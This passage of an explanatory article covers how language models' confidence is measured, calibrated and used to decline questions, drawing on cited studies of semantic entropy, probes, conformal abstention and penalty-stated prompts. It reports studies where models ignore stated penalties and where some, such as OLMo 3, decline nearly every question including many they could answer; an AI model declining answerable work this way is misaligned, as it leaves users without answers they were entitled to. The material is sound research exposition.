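| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten replies meant the same and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. If no two replies used exactly the same words, counting wordings instead of meanings would also give 2.30 here.

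The share of replies in the largest group, 0.6 in the example, can be compared directly with t, but entropy can't, because it is not a probability. If the share is calibrated, a system should give the majority answer at a penalty of 1 and decline at a penalty of 3. Entropy also depends on how the remaining replies are divided. If six replies had one meaning and the other four each had a different meaning, the largest share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would be 1.23.

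Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks, all using models trained for chat or instruction-following. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. It needs no labelled answers, so it is easy to apply to a new subject, but it requires generating ten replies to every question and comparing them.

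The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated the replies as having different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was none. A more basic limit is that repeating the question only reveals errors that vary. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

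### Probes

While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. They have the model answer many questions, record its activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to these marks.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply. The best signal based on token probabilities reached 0.75, and P(True) reached 0.74. Token position may help explain why a related method, which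 used the model's final activations, averaged only 0.687 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests and did worse than semantic entropy.

Once trained, a probe takes very little computation to run. But it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, so outside users can't apply one to most commercial systems. It also detects something narrower than truth in general. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others, the probes rarely did better than token probabilities alone, except between tasks that called for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

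Probes can reveal information that the model's answers don't reflect. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and had the probe pick one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. This shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

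Errors that a model repeats are hard for probes to detect too. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of answering on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that got many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that mostly got the same wrong answer.

### Measuring a signal

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a single number on calibration. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

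ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A calibrated signal has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. Measured ECE depends on the choice of bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not require grouping answers into bins. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Some training methods, including *CALIBER* (2026), use the same squared error as a reward.

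Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right. The table compares three signals for these ten answers. The constant signal is 0.6 for every answer. The coarse signal is 0.8 for five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 for the other five, of which two are right. The inflated signal is 0.98 for the right answers and 0.93 for the wrong ones.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Total score at L = 3 | Total with the best cut-off |
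|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Inflated | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1 | −6 | 6 |

As with the five questions earlier, the constant signal is calibrated but can't help the system choose which questions to answer. The inflated signal has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, but with any cut-off between 0.93 and 0.98 the system would give all six right answers and no wrong ones. In practice, someone has to find that cut-off using other questions, which is a separate problem.

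A falling ECE can also be misleading. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. ECE improved because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. The AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.809, which means the model's confidence was no more useful for identifying the remaining errors.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each value of a signal with a better estimate of how often answers with that value are right. Temperature scaling does this with one number, T. It divides the model's scores by T before converting them into probabilities, so a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The T used is the one that best fits a set of labelled answers.

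For a choice between two options, such as True and False, dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.76, as the odds drop from 19 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. The same T lowers the inflated signal from 0.98 to 0.83 and from 0.93 to 0.74. At a penalty of 3, the system would now answer the questions it gets right and decline the others. But the wrong answers would still have a confidence of 0.74 when their accuracy is zero, and at a penalty of 1 the system would give them all. No value of T can move a two-option confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

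Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It finds the best-fitting curve from signal to accuracy, requiring only that the curve never falls as the signal rises, so it can map a signal of 0.93 to an accuracy of almost 0. Suppose five equal groups of answers, ordered from lowest to highest signal, are right 30%, 50%, 40%, 80% and 90% of the time. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 45% to both. However, isotonic regression needs more labelled answers, and merging groups gives the same estimate to answers whose signals differed.

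Moon used isotonic regression to turn P(True) into a probability and let a program outside the model apply the threshold. For OLMo 3 7B at a penalty of 3, the average score per question was −0.042 when the program had 100 labelled answers to learn from, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540.

The labels have to come from similar questions, though. Moon also fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. At the same penalty, the twelve models then answered 29% of the questions on average and scored less than they would have by answering none. A curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. A P(True) of 0.9 evidently corresponds to different success rates on well-known and obscure subjects, and P(True) alone is not enough to tell which rate applies.

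### What later training does

After pretraining, developers train a model further in several stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate good replies. Preference optimisation trains it to favour replies that people or other models rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reinforces solutions that pass a program's check, for example in mathematics, and produces much of the ability of current reasoning models.

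Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, which have only been through pretraining, but they also looked briefly at one trained with human feedback. Its confidence matched its accuracy poorly, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The result suggested that later training exaggerates a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a single temperature could not correct.

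*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning, but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would reduce its error in predicting text, which pretraining minimises. If the correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning have other objectives, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

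They ran more than 650 experiments, and the results largely support this. For each question, they drew 50 replies and measured confidence as the share of replies with the most common meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also undergone preference optimisation.

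Moon found that the change occurs at the same stage. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the increase, and the AUROC hardly changed. The 2022 result therefore still holds for multiple-choice answers from small open models.

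The evidence on open-ended questions is less reassuring. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Expected calibration error was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 after post-training. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B.

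Huang and colleagues attribute most of this to changes in the models' parameters and not to the chat format, but their figures suggest that the format matters at least as much. In a separate test of three model pairs, they gave the post-trained models the questions without the usual chat markers. This removed about half of the additional confident errors for Mistral-7B and about 85% for LLaMA-3-8B, where the count fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. A confidence signal measured in one prompt format may therefore not be reliable in another.

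They also found that semantic entropy stopped working after post-training, with the AUROC dropping from 0.78 to 0.51. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who got between 0.78 and 0.81 from three families of post-trained models. The two studies used different models, and Huang and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1. A lower temperature makes repeated replies more alike, and sharper probabilities could have the same effect. If a model's top answers to two questions have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the token probabilities still rank them, but ten replies will usually be unanimous for both. Agreement among samples may therefore stop helping to predict correctness in models whose token probabilities still do.

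Reinforcement learning for reasoning pushes confidence up further. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made overconfidence worse, even as accuracy improved. Reasoning can also make models underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models were told to reason step by step through school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a modest share of the 50 replies.

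Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning lowered its average confidence from 85% to 76% and its ECE from 0.741 to 0.474, which is still very poor. Reasoning does not guarantee good calibration, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had an ECE of 0.816.

A signal's usefulness can also depend on when it is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with different methods. They used the concentration of the model's next-token probabilities as a confidence signal. Before any reasoning, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.594 for predicting which problems the original model would solve. After reinforcement learning, the average was 0.320, well below chance,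 so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail.

Once the reinforcement-learning model had finished reasoning, its confidence was useful. Taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points for two other copies of the model, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other trained to match a larger model's token probabilities on the copy's own solutions. The latter had the best confidence signal before reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.644. A system built on the reinforcement-learning model would therefore have to finish reasoning before it could sensibly decline a problem, because the earlier signal would lead it to decline the wrong ones.

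## How can the error rate be held below a chosen limit?

In selective prediction, a designer leaves the model unchanged, picks a confidence signal and sets a cut-off. A separate program returns the answers whose signal reaches the cut-off and replaces the others with "I don't know". The signal must separate right answers from wrong ones well, but it doesn't have to be calibrated.

The threshold rule requires someone to decide how heavily to penalise an error, which can be hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver when it is unsure. Few people could put a number on how bad each handover or mistake is. It is easier to set a limit on selective risk, such as 2%, and look for the cut-off that lets the model answer the most questions within that limit.

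### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. To draw one, an evaluator sorts a set of marked answers from the highest signal to the lowest, then goes down the list and records the risk and coverage so far after each answer.

At 100% coverage, the curve shows the model's ordinary error rate. If the signal carries no information, the curve is roughly flat at that rate. With a perfect signal, it stays at 0 until all the right answers are included, then rises. To apply a limit, one finds the greatest coverage at which the curve is still below that limit.

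The curve also shows which of two signals is better. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two signals using the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they used the probability of the top label, and more than 20% when they used a signal based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

For language models, selective risk sometimes falls only slightly as coverage drops. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information that a question required and rate their confidence in each item. The models then answered only if the average rating reached a cut-off. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered coverage from 94.5% to 87.6%, but selective risk only from 11.5% to 10.3%. Those figures imply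 that about seven in ten of the additional answers withheld would have been right.

### An average can hide bad answers

A model can keep its selective risk below a limit even if some of its answers have no more than a t chance of being right. As with the five questions earlier, safe answers can offset doubtful ones in the average.

Suppose a system has a 99% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 20. If it answers all 100, it can expect 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 errors, which is within a 10% limit. But with a penalty of 9 points per error, the threshold for answering is 0.9, so the system should decline the last 20. Answering the first 80 earns an expected 72 points, and answering the other 20 would lose an expected 60.

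A method that maximises coverage under an error limit will include doubtful answers, because each very safe answer makes room for a doubtful one. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results show how large this effect can be. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the error rate among only the answers that each higher limit adds.

| Limit on selective risk | Coverage | Measured selective risk | Error rate among the added answers |
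|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 43% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 60% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 15% | 71% | 14.7% | 41% |
| 20% | 82% | 19.5% | 53% |
| 25% | 91% | 24.5% | 66% |

The network's error rate stayed within every limit. But raising the limit from 10% to 15% added answers of which 41% were wrong. As a group, these answers were not accurate enough to give under the points rule with t = 0.85.

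### Watson's buzzer

IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, applied a threshold to each answer separately. In *Jeopardy!*, the first player to buzz may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that Watson's default threshold was close to 50%.

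However, staying silent leaves the clue to the opponents. Tesauro and colleagues therefore measured each outcome by its effect on the chance of winning the game. Let a right answer raise that chance by G, and let silence change it by N, which is negative because an opponent may score. A wrong answer costs G and also gives the opponents their turn. With confidence c, buzzing pays when

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, or c ≥ G/(2G − N).

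For an average human contestant facing a $1,000 clue early in the game, G was about 3.25 percentage points and N about −0.96, so the threshold was 44%. The researchers thought a 50% threshold may still have been prudent for Watson, because it was slightly overconfident around that level and its wrong answers often revealed the right one.

Near the end of a game, the best threshold could move much further. With one $2,000 clue left before the final round and opponents on $13,000 and $6,600, the best threshold was 0.12 if Watson had just under $13,000 and 0.65 if it had just over. In one practice game, it was 0 when Watson had $28,000, its nearest rival had $13,500 and the last clue was worth $800. A leader with more than twice the second score cannot lose the final round, and Watson would still have had that lead after a wrong answer. The rival had to answer the clue correctly to keep a chance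 of winning, whether Watson answered wrongly or stayed silent, so a wrong guess would not have hurt Watson's chances.

Watson calculated thresholds like these only for the last five clues before the final round, because IBM couldn't check the accuracy of its quick approximation earlier in the game. Watson used them in practice games against former champions. By that stage in the second game of the televised match, it was certain to win whether it buzzed or not.

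### A bound from a calibration set

Holding an average below a limit requires a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known answers. Suppose it contains 400 questions, a particular cut-off lets through 200 answers and 10 of them are wrong. The observed selective risk is 5%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample happened to be a lucky one. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this as follows:

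1. The designer chooses a limit and a small probability of failure, δ.
2. A program sorts the calibration questions by confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle.
3. It counts the answers above the cut-off, n, and the errors among them, e.
4. It finds the error rate b at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ′, by solving Σ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, where j runs from 0 to e.
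5. If b is below the limit, the program lowers the cut-off to admit more answers. Otherwise it raises the cut-off.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5, halving the range each time, and reports the last cut-off with its b.

With 10 errors in 200 answers and δ′ = 0.05, b is 8.3%. If the true error rate were higher than that, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. But a search through 400 questions tests nine cut-offs, and one of them may look good by luck, so the method uses δ′ = δ/9, or about 0.0056. This raises b to 10.3%. Under a limit of 10%, the program therefore rejects this cut-off, even though only 5% of the answers in the sample were wrong.

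The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution. If they are, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the selective risk on future questions is no higher than the reported bound b. This holds for any confidence signal, even a useless one, but with a poor signal the system can answer few questions within the limit.

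### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to language models. Its system takes Gemini Pro's most probable answer, samples ten more and asks the model how many agree with the first. The system abstains if too few agree.

They limit the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, including the declined ones. Raising the cut-off cannot increase this rate, but it can raise or lower selective risk, so a binary search on selective risk may end on a cut-off that misses the limit. In that case, the bound b reported by Geifman and El-Yaniv's method is still valid, but the user has to check that it is below the chosen limit.

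For n calibration questions, e wrong answers and a limit α, the rule is to choose the lowest cut-off for which

(e + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 10 wrong answers to 400 questions, the left side is 11/401, or 2.7%. The cut-off therefore meets a 3% limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions, although it failed a 10% limit on selective risk.

The rule relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the system is no more likely to get the new question wrong than any of the others. The extra 1 in the formula covers the worst case, in which the system gets the new question wrong.

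The guarantee is that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. A particular calibration set may produce a cut-off with a higher error rate, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter versions that hold with probability 1 − δ. All of these versions measure errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so a system that answers one question in ten and gets half of its answers wrong meets a limit of 5%.

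In one test, the researchers set a limit of 10% and used 3,200 calibration questions about when an event could have happened. With agreement as the signal, the system answered 8.2% of new questions wrongly and declined 11.7%. With the probability of the answer's words as the signal, it answered 8.4% wrongly but declined 21.9%.

Later work mostly returns to errors among the answers given. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users can see whether a system has answered, so they need to know how likely a given answer is to be right. They derive a lower bound on this probability by treating the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. This leaves out some of the sampling error that the other methods allow for, so the bound is only approximate.

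Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv. The designer fixes a list of K cut-offs in advance, tests each with δ/K and, from those that pass, keeps the one that lets the model answer the most questions. With 100 cut-offs and δ = 0.05, 10 errors in 200 answers give a bound of about 12% on the error rate. The algorithm printed in the paper tests each cut-off with δ instead of δ/K, so a program that copies it doesn't have the guarantee in the paper's theorem.

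*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that uses partial feedback on its decisions to adjust its abstentions as questions arrive, instead of relying on a fixed calibration set.

| Method | What it limits | Form of the guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Wrong answers as a share of answers | Probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, for the reported bound | Independent draws from one distribution |
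| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, basic rule | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | On average over calibration sets | Exchangeability |
| Dong and Shinnou | Wrong answers as a share of answers | Probability 1 − δ that any cut-off returned meets the limit | Exchangeability as stated, but the proof uses independence |
| *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* | Wrong answers as a share of answers, over a stream | The allowance above the limit shrinks as the stream lengthens | Feedback may be partial and adversarial |

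All four methods accept or decline a whole answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains that conformal methods for longer texts usually split the text into claims and remove the doubtful ones. If a language model then rewrites the remaining text to make it read smoothly, it may invent new claims.

### How much must the system decline, and how many labels does it need?

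No cut-off can meet a strict limit without declining a minimum share of questions. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and let the system answer a share q with a selective risk of at most α. The answers contain at most αq errors. The declined questions can account for at most 1 − q more, so μ ≤ αq + 1 − q. Rearranging gives

share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applied this formula to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the average error rate was 44%, so a limit of 10% required declining at least 38% of the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the error rate was 80% and the minimum was 78%. Only a perfect signal reaches these minimums. The most successful of three methods found an acceptable cut-off in 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and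 limit, with limits of up to 20%.

A low limit also requires many labelled questions. Even if a system makes no errors on the calibration set, the binomial bound with δ = 0.05 falls below 10% only after 29 answers and below 1% only after 299. A search over several cut-offs needs more. The basic conformal rule needs just 99 questions for a limit of 1%, because its guarantee holds only on average.

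The labels can be wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a program to decide whether a long answer matched the reference, and checked 100 of its decisions by hand. A common measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes. Asking a language model to compare the answers, with an adjusted threshold, reduced this to 4. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is as large as one of the two limits they tested on these questions.

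### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. Suppose that, of the 200 calibration answers above the cut-off, 180 concern familiar subjects and are wrong 2% of the time, while 20 concern obscure subjects and are wrong 32% of the time. That makes 10 errors in 200 answers, or 5%. If obscure subjects later make up half of the answers, selective risk rises to 17%, even though the model is as reliable on each kind of subject as before. A system that declined every question it had less than a 0.9 chance of answering correctly would keep its expected error rate at or below 10% for any mix of questions, but it would need an accurate probability for each kind of question.

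The relation between signal and accuracy can change too, as it did when Moon applied a curve fitted on TriviaQA to PopQA. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's overall error rate exceeded the limit. The error rate among answered questions exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the cut-off after each answer did not help, but this is weak evidence against adaptive methods in general, because the rule as Kotte prints it lowers the cut-off after an error and lets more answers through. A monitor with full feedback on the new questions certified none of the 16 transfers, so it gave no false assurance.

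*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes a cut-off on a held-out calibration set but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee about future error rates, for example when the distribution of questions shifts. A designer who wants a guarantee after such a shift needs a fresh labelled sample of the new questions. The same applies after a change of model, prompt or sampling settings, because the old calibration answers no longer represent the system's output.

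## Do models follow a penalty stated in the prompt?

In selective prediction, a program outside the model compares a confidence signal with a cut-off. Under an open rubric, the model makes that comparison itself. Threshold compliance means that the model answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold.

A model that abstains more when its prompt includes a rubric may not be following the stated threshold, because the rubric's mention of abstaining could alone change the model's replies, whatever the threshold. Moon therefore separates three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. Telling the model it may say "I don't know" helps only with the first.

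### Two checks that need no access to the model's beliefs

Nobody can directly observe the probability a model acts on, but compliance has consequences that show up in its replies. Suppose the model has a fixed probability of being correct for each question, whatever threshold the prompt states. A compliant model answers the questions whose probability is above t. Any probability above 0.9 is also above 0.5, so the model must also answer at 0.5 every question that it answers at 0.9. This gives two checks:

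- **Coverage check:** coverage must not rise as t rises.
- **Reversal check:** the model must not decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one.

A model can pass the coverage check and fail the reversal check. For example, it might answer questions 1, 2 and 3 out of five at a threshold of 0.5, and questions 1 and 5 at 0.9. Coverage falls from 60% to 40%, as it should, but the model skips question 5 at the lower threshold and answers it at the higher one. No fixed probability for that question can explain this, because it would have to be both below 0.5 and above 0.9.

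The checks work even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, since they assume only that the probabilities stay the same. Passing them doesn't prove compliance, because a model that always abstains or always answers passes both. Failing them is stronger evidence of non-compliance, but a stated threshold might change the model's probabilities, and random variation in its replies can cause some reversals.

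### Does abstention follow the stated number?

Moon, an independent researcher, ran both checks in a preprint from November 2026. The main experiment used four small open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon tested three versions of each, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and as finally released, for 12 in total. The prompt used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, which gives the probability below which the model should abstain and the credit it will get for abstaining. On 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, Moon also tried adding a line instructing the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

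At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, although this is equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the released models and three larger ones abstained.

| Model | No line, no rule | No line, t = 0.5 | No line, t = 0.9 | With line, no rule | With line, t = 0.5 | With line, t = 0.9 |
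|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 94 |
| Mean of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

With the line, stating a threshold of 0.5 in the prompt raised average abstention from 54% to 93%. But the models reacted much more to the presence of a rule than to the number in it.

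Without the line, the 12 versions failed the coverage check because average abstention fell by 5.5 points between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. They also failed the reversal check. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, they made decisions that no fixed probabilities could produce on an average of 13.5% of questions. The share was 1.4% for the best version and 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

With the line, reversals affected at most 7.6% of questions for any version, mostly because the models declined almost everything. The released OLMo 3 behaved as if its probability of being right was below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those questions, it was right on 32%, so some were probably worth answering at a penalty of 1.

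An abstention rate of 93% also leaves little room for a rise, but that can't be the whole explanation. Four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line in place, yet raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Rewording the rule had larger effects than changing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" but set no threshold, abstention was 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that the "I abstain" line worked because it named the reply, not because it asked for a short one. Moon's design can't fully separate the two explanations.

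Abstentions were difficult to count. A language model graded the replies, and without the line, 12.7% of all replies declined openly, while another 7.7% were graded as abstentions although their first sentence did not decline to answer. The grader agreed with the labels from a blind audit on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, so its judgements were mostly reasonable. A program that searches for phrases such as "I don't know" would have found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families.

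Wang and colleagues found that ten models from larger developers, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, were similarly insensitive to the penalty. In their experiment, RiskEval, the prompt stated a penalty of up to 100 points, offered "ABSTAIN" for 0 points, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. They used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models abstained about as often when the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of them were usually wrong. Telling them to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

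The models' stated confidence also stayed the same. It should stay the same even in a model that follows the penalty, since the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect whether an answer is true.

Offering "ABSTAIN" had little effect in RiskEval, although one line had a large effect in Moon's study. RiskEval's prompt also asked for the model's best answer, which may have encouraged it to answer rather than abstain. Models also respond very differently to the same instruction. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%.

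### Paying the model to abstain

I-CALM is a prompt with three parts. It asks for a confidence, announces the points for each outcome and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The main version gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The general formula from the beginning gives the threshold:

t = (a − w)/(c − w) = (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7.

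Without the reward for abstaining, the threshold would be (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Subtracting 0.4 from all three scores and dividing by 0.6 expresses the same scheme as a single penalty, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and about −2.33 for an error.

Zong and colleagues also tested extreme payoffs with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, apparently without the five principles. The next table adds the threshold each scheme implies. The coverage figures follow from their published error rates.

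| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold t | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 42% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 75% | 45% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | none | 43% | 29% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made the model decline nearly everything, but coverage stayed at about 69%. The effect of a 40-point reward for abstaining was clear but still far too small. Even an answer certain to be right would then earn 39 points less than abstaining, so the model should never have answered.

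The reward for abstaining therefore influenced GPT-5 mini more than the penalty did. This seems to conflict with Moon's result, because t is the credit for abstaining in Moon's wording. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything may matter more than how much it earns. That would fit the small effect of changing t between 0.5 and 0.9, and the reward of 40 would then be an extreme case outside the usual range.

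The full I-CALM prompt made abstention better targeted. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention to see which withheld answers would have been right. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers but only 19% of its right ones. Removing the payoffs raised coverage from 56% to 76% and selective risk from 36% to 43%. When the prompt no longer asked for a confidence, coverage fell to 25% and the model withheld many more right answers.

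These decisions were still a poor response to the announced scoring rule. GPT-5 mini got 64.5% of its answers right, so it averaged 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points per answer, while abstaining would have scored 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged about 0.36 per answer and Llama 3 8B slightly less than 0. All three would have scored higher by never answering. Zong and colleagues were trying to improve the models' choice of which answers to withhold, not to maximise points, so this doesn't count against their main claim. But it does mean that a prompt can improve selective answering without producing threshold compliance.

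### Can a model apply a threshold to a probability it is given?

A model might ignore a penalty because it can't do the calculation, or because it can't estimate its chances of being right. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by removing parts of the task. They tested larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), general academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

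In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing is then the best choice unless the model is certain of its answer, in which case answering and refusing score the same. But the models refused only 6–42% of GPQA questions. The same models could avoid a bad bet on its own, refusing 93–99% of the time when the researchers replaced the question with a gamble among four options.

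Overconfidence probably does not explain the GPQA result, because when a right answer earns nothing, even a fully confident model gains nothing by answering rather than refusing. Wu and colleagues think the models have the separate skills but fail to combine them.

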